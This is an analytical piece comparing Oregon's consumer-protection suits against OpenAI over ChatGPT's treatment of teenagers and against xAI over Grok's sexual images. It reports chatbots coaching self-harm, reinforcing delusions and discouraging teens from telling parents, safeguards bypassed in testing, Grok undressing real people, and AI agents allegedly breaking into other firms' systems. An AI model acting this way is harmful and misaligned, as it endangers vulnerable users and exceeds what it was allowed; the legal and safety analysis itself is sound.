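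Common Sense Media also sent ChatGPT 201 prompts that it judged to need a crisis or medical resource. ChatGPT offered one 74% of the time, and named a crisis hotline 23% of the time. It encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult 94% of the time, but the testers did not count that as a resource. So ChatGPT had still encouraged the child to talk to an adult in at least three-quarters of the cases counted as failures. That is better than saying nothing, but it would have left a teenager with no trusted adult without help.

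The testers used accounts set to age 13 and linked to a parent, so these failures happened where OpenAI's protections should be strongest. The results are therefore good evidence about the protections the company promised, but poor evidence about how often real children receive bad answers, because the testers chose the prompts.

On 7 October, nearly six weeks before Oregon sued, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it was unaware of these problems when Oregon sued in November.

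CCDH, whose count of Grok's images both states cite, has supplied evidence against OpenAI as well. It says its *Fake Friend* research is helping Oregon's case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). (The article gives the last word of the group's name as "Harm" instead of "Hate", but it is evidently the same one, because it also mentions Virginia's use of its research against Musk's companies.)

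CCDH's newer study, *Safety Not Found*, reports that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when researchers used simple ways to bypass the safeguards, and that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost every case where a child seemed to be in crisis. Oregon probably didn't use these findings in its complaint, which it filed on 17 November, because Newsroom America published them on the 23rd. The state could use them later, but it would first need to establish how CCDH decided that a response was harmful. CCDH's broad definition of a "sexualized" image raises the same question, and both defendants have an interest in discrediting the group's methods.

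### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would continue to work with experts and build more safeguards. He pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to a user's age, and said OpenAI wanted AI policies "that apply to the entire AI industry and not just one company". OPB notes that this statement was nearly identical to the one OpenAI issued in October, when eight other states sued.

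OpenAI went a little further in the October version. It called its protections for young people "industry-leading" and said many other AI products lacked them, but conceded that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost of an article from the newsletter Platformer. The concession would help OpenAI more if parents had read it before letting their children use ChatGPT.

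Neither statement answers the accusation that OpenAI misdescribed its product. Parental controls can exist without doing what a company told parents they would do. SpaceXSI's statement about Grok also didn't address whether the company had described its product accurately. SpaceXSI did, however, blame "bad actors" who broke its rules, while OpenAI did not accuse the children of anything.

OpenAI objected to policies for "just one company," much as Musk objected in January that regulators were ignoring other apps. Rayfield sued both companies within a week of each other, so he is in a good position to answer both objections.

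### No single Oregon case

Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon led his office to sue. He said the suit came from incidents across the country and a concern that technology was moving faster than consumer protection.

Two recent events at Oregon schools had raised questions about teenagers and online platforms, OPB reports. In September a student released toxic chemicals at a Portland high school, and prosecutors blamed online extremist groups for influencing the incident. In October a teenager shot and killed three children and a teacher at an elementary school in Bend, and sources linked the shooting to such groups. Rayfield declined to say whether OpenAI's products had any involvement, citing the ongoing investigation.

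The lack of a local case should not hurt Oregon's deception claim. The state does not have to show that anyone in Oregon lost money, and it alleges that ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users there. The claim for damages could be weaker without a local case, since a court will want to know who was injured and how before awarding compensation.

Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, took a different approach in June. Its complaint cites the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, as an example of the danger to minors. It also cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims for negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, fraudulent misrepresentation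 and violation of the state's consumer law. To prove several of these claims, Florida will have to connect ChatGPT to particular injuries, which Oregon can largely avoid if it relies only on the UTPA.

Florida also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of ignoring safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Virginia and Oregon did not name Musk as a defendant in their Grok suits, though Virginia alleges that he led the decision to build a strategy on sexual content.

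### The Keeping Kids Safe Initiative

Rayfield announced the OpenAI suit together with the Keeping Kids Safe Initiative, which his office describes as a statewide effort to protect children online and offline. Six days later, Duncan presented the Grok suit as part of the same "ongoing" initiative.

The initiative also includes a similar suit against Meta, according to *Oregon sues OpenAI for $2 billion, alleging it endangered children, misled public* (Baumhardt, 2026). Oregon's claims against Meta date from 2023, before Rayfield took office. So the initiative partly renames work the state was already doing, and the OpenAI and Grok suits extend a legal argument it had already made against a social media company.

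The initiative's name fits the ChatGPT case better than the Grok case, because Oregon's allegations against OpenAI are almost entirely about young people. Most of the people strangers used Grok to undress in images were women. Rayfield has reason to emphasize children, since the images of them are the most serious part of the Grok case. But if the state treats that case mainly as a child safety case, adults could get less attention in any settlement.

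### The eight states that sued in October

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Counting Florida's suit, Oregon was at least the tenth state to sue the company.

The eight states make the same central claim as Oregon, that ChatGPT harmed young users and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Much of their case concerns the chatbot's personality, which they allege OpenAI designed to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it. They allege that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages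 them from telling parents or friends. Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting young people's data.

Oregon's allegation of emotional dependence overlaps with this, but its suit seems narrower, as it concentrates on children and on whether specific safety features work. The eight states also cite incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into other organizations' computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Reports of Oregon's suit mention no such demand, and a judge in a consumer case would probably find it much easier to order working parental alerts than such a restriction.

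The eight states also allege a public nuisance, as New Mexico did against Meta. Oregon is not reported to have made that claim against OpenAI, so the state may find it harder to win broad changes to ChatGPT or money for treatment.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the October suits as a coordinated bipartisan effort, while Newsroom America says they have a "notable partisan cast". Both descriptions rest on the fact that seven of the attorneys general are Republicans and one, Kris Mayes of Arizona, is a Democrat.

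The October suits are further evidence that Republican attorneys general will use consumer protection law against a large AI company. Idaho and Arizona both signed the January letter to xAI but have since sued OpenAI instead. Reluctance to sue Musk could explain Idaho's choice, but it explains Arizona's less well, because Arizona's attorney general, Mayes, had already announced an investigation of Grok. Perhaps both states thought ChatGPT was more urgent because it has more users and families have linked deaths to it.

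More states could follow. New York is leading 42 states in an investigation of OpenAI, according to Newsroom America. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* names California as a co-leader and says the investigation also covers older people and other vulnerable users. OpenAI says it is cooperating.

All of these cases are modeled on the litigation against Meta. Forty-two attorneys general sued the company in 2023, and the resulting settlement could cost it up to $18 billion. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) also describes the October suits as extending the states' scrutiny from social media to AI.

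### Where does $2.035 billion come from?

Neither OPB nor Megaw explains how Oregon arrived at its figure of $2.035 billion. The state may have multiplied the UTPA's maximum penalty of $25,000 by 81,400 violations, which gives exactly that amount. Oregon has roughly a quarter of a million residents aged 13 to 17, so 81,400 is a believable count of its teenage ChatGPT users, and the New Mexico jury counted Meta's violations in much the same way.

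But the exact match doesn't show that the $2.035 billion was calculated from penalties. A million dollars is 40 times the $25,000 maximum penalty, so any whole number of millions divides evenly by it. Press accounts also suggest that the sum is not made up of penalties. OPB describes it as damages to compensate Oregonians. Megaw calls it a minimum damages claim and reports that the state separately requests civil penalties for each willful violation. If Megaw is right, the penalties would be added to the $2.035 billion, and the figure of 81,400 would be unrelated to it.

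The two accounts differ on who lost the money. OPB says it was the people of Oregon, while according to Megaw, the state says it has suffered financial harm itself and expects more expenses as it deals with the problem. To recover its own costs, Oregon would need records of what it spent on things like mental health care, and a way to work out how much of that spending ChatGPT caused.

"Damages" is also a strange word here, because under the UTPA private plaintiffs can get damages, while the attorney general can get penalties and refunds. Refunds can't plausibly account for $2.035 billion. If ChatGPT had 500,000 users in Oregon, that would be about $4,000 each, or 17 years of a $20 monthly subscription. ChatGPT is four years old, and many users pay nothing.

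So either Oregon has another legal basis for the money, or "damages" is a loose label for a sum that includes penalties. If it does include penalties, the figure of 81,400 violations might be right. For now, that figure is a guess that fits the total but conflicts with Megaw's description of the claim.

In the Grok suit, Oregon claims more than $1 million, a figure that may do little more than put the case in a court fee bracket. Oregon's court fees rise with the amount claimed, and one of the steps is at $1 million. The final total will depend on how many violations the court counts. The difference between the two claims therefore doesn't mean the state thinks ChatGPT did 2,000 times as much damage as Grok.

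### The two Oregon suits compared

| | OpenAI | Grok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | UTPA | UTPA |
| Court | Multnomah County Circuit Court | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Alleged harm | Messages about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; emotional dependence | Sexual images of real people, including children |
| Who was harmed | Mainly children who used ChatGPT | Mainly women, and some children, many of whom never used Grok |
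| What the company promised | A product safe for children, with age detection, parental controls and alerts | "Zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation, and safeguards against it |
| Main evidence | Tests with simulated children's accounts | Counts of public images, tests, reports to the CyberTipline |
| Sum claimed | At least $2.035 billion, with civil penalties reported as separate | More than $1 million |
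| Other remedies | Stronger age checks and safeguards, clearer information about risks, working alerts | Permanent injunction, disgorgement, attorney fees |
| Earlier warnings | Attorneys general's letters in 2025, a multistate investigation, nine state lawsuits | An attorneys general's letter in 2025, the joint letter of January 2026 |
| Partner state | None reported | Virginia |

One of the earlier warnings went to both OpenAI and xAI. In August 2025, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to them and ten other AI companies about chatbots that had sexually inappropriate conversations with children. According to the Louisiana Attorney General, the coalition demanded policies against sexualizing children and mentioned cases in which chatbots had allegedly encouraged teenagers toward suicide and murder. The Illinois Attorney General, who co-led the letter, says it ended with a warning that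 the companies would answer for harm they knowingly caused to children.

The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reports that a few weeks later the two states' attorneys general met OpenAI's lawyers and wrote to the company about reports of how its products interacted with children. These letters could help Oregon show willfulness in both cases. They are more specific about conversations than about pictures, so they are more damaging to OpenAI. The January 2026 letter is better evidence against xAI, but only for what happened after it was sent.

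OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, so its promises about that product can't have misled a parent in 2025. For earlier harm, Oregon will need to point to older statements about safety or show that OpenAI hid defects it knew about.

Both cases are in the same court, so some questions will come up in both, such as whether the UTPA protects people who use a product for free, as many users of ChatGPT and X do. One trial judge's ruling would not bind another, but if either case reaches Oregon's Court of Appeals, that court's answer would govern both.

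### Text and images

Deception claims work much the same way for text and images, because the court compares what the company said with what the product did. The medium matters more when the state asks a judge to change the product.

The First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, and Minnesota's highest court has upheld a narrow law on sharing private sexual images of adults. Conversations with teenagers about suicide or food do not fall into a comparable category. Much of what a chatbot could say on those subjects is lawful, and some of it is helpful. An order requiring Grok to refuse to undress real people in images is therefore easier to write and defend on appeal than one specifying how ChatGPT must answer a child in distress.

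Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech. Oregon has reduced this risk by asking for changes that mostly don't restrict the content of individual answers, such as better age checks, clearer information about risks, and alerts that work. These changes could still face a free-speech challenge, especially the age checks, but the state could tie each one to something OpenAI had told parents.

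Images are also easier to judge than text. A reviewer can look at one picture and decide whether it shows a real woman in a sexual pose. A sentence from ChatGPT may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another, depending on what the child wrote an hour or a week before. Oregon will probably need OpenAI's own records to show what happened in long conversations, whereas much of the evidence about Grok was public.

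Section 230 seems a weaker defense for OpenAI than for the companies behind Grok, which can point to the photographs users supplied. When a child asks ChatGPT a question, OpenAI's model writes the whole answer, and OpenAI has no social network on which the answer spreads.

### A customer and a stranger

A 13-year-old who uses ChatGPT is dealing with OpenAI, even if the child doesn't pay. Oregon therefore doesn't have to stretch consumer law to cover ChatGPT's young users, as it does to cover a woman who never used Grok.

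The difference matters most for Oregon's claim that the companies acted unconscionably. A lonely teenager who believes a chatbot cares about them comes close to the UTPA's example of a customer whose ignorance a company exploits. According to OPB, Oregon also accuses OpenAI of causing an "unfair, unjust, shocking, and unconscionable outcome". If one judge accepts the argument for ChatGPT and another rejects it for Grok, the most likely reason would be the victims' relationship to the product.

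Oregon's case against OpenAI has its own complication, because the state says that OpenAI deceived parents but that ChatGPT harmed their children. This usually isn't an obstacle, since parents decide what their children may use. But Oregon also alleges that OpenAI often fails to check for parental consent, which means that some parents never knew about the account and may never have read anything about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI could argue that it can't have misled those parents. The state has a good answer, because the 2023 ruling on 5-hour Energy suggests that it doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a false statement.

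Causation is harder to prove with ChatGPT than with Grok. A woman in a fake sexual picture is harmed once Grok makes it public, whatever her state of mind beforehand. Self-harm usually has several causes. Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT. That argument may matter little for an injunction or civil penalties. If the $2.035 billion really is compensation, it could matter a lot, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to contest the cause of every injury the state relies on.

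### Harm through users and harm to them

Users asked for nearly every nonconsensual picture that Grok made, and they were often the main wrongdoers in the ordinary sense. The companies could therefore respond to the lawsuits by blaming users who had broken their rules. In the typical case that Oregon describes against OpenAI, the user is the person harmed. OpenAI could say that a child lied about their age or got round a safeguard, but that defence is hard to make for a company that advertises protection for 13-year-olds, because age checks and parental controls exist to deal with such behaviour.

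This also affects what counts as an adequate safeguard. xAI could have prevented much of the abuse by having Grok refuse certain requests, as rival chatbots did when Reuters tested them. But a flat refusal may be the wrong response to a teenager who mentions suicide, since it could end the conversation just when the child most needs to hear about a hotline or a trusted adult. Oregon will have to persuade the court that ChatGPT should have responded in a particular way, and experts may disagree about which response is best.

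The distinction has exceptions. Oregon also links ChatGPT to violence by children against other people, and in those cases the company could argue that someone else committed the crime, as with Grok. Some of Grok's victims were themselves X users, so their position is similar to that of the children in the OpenAI case.
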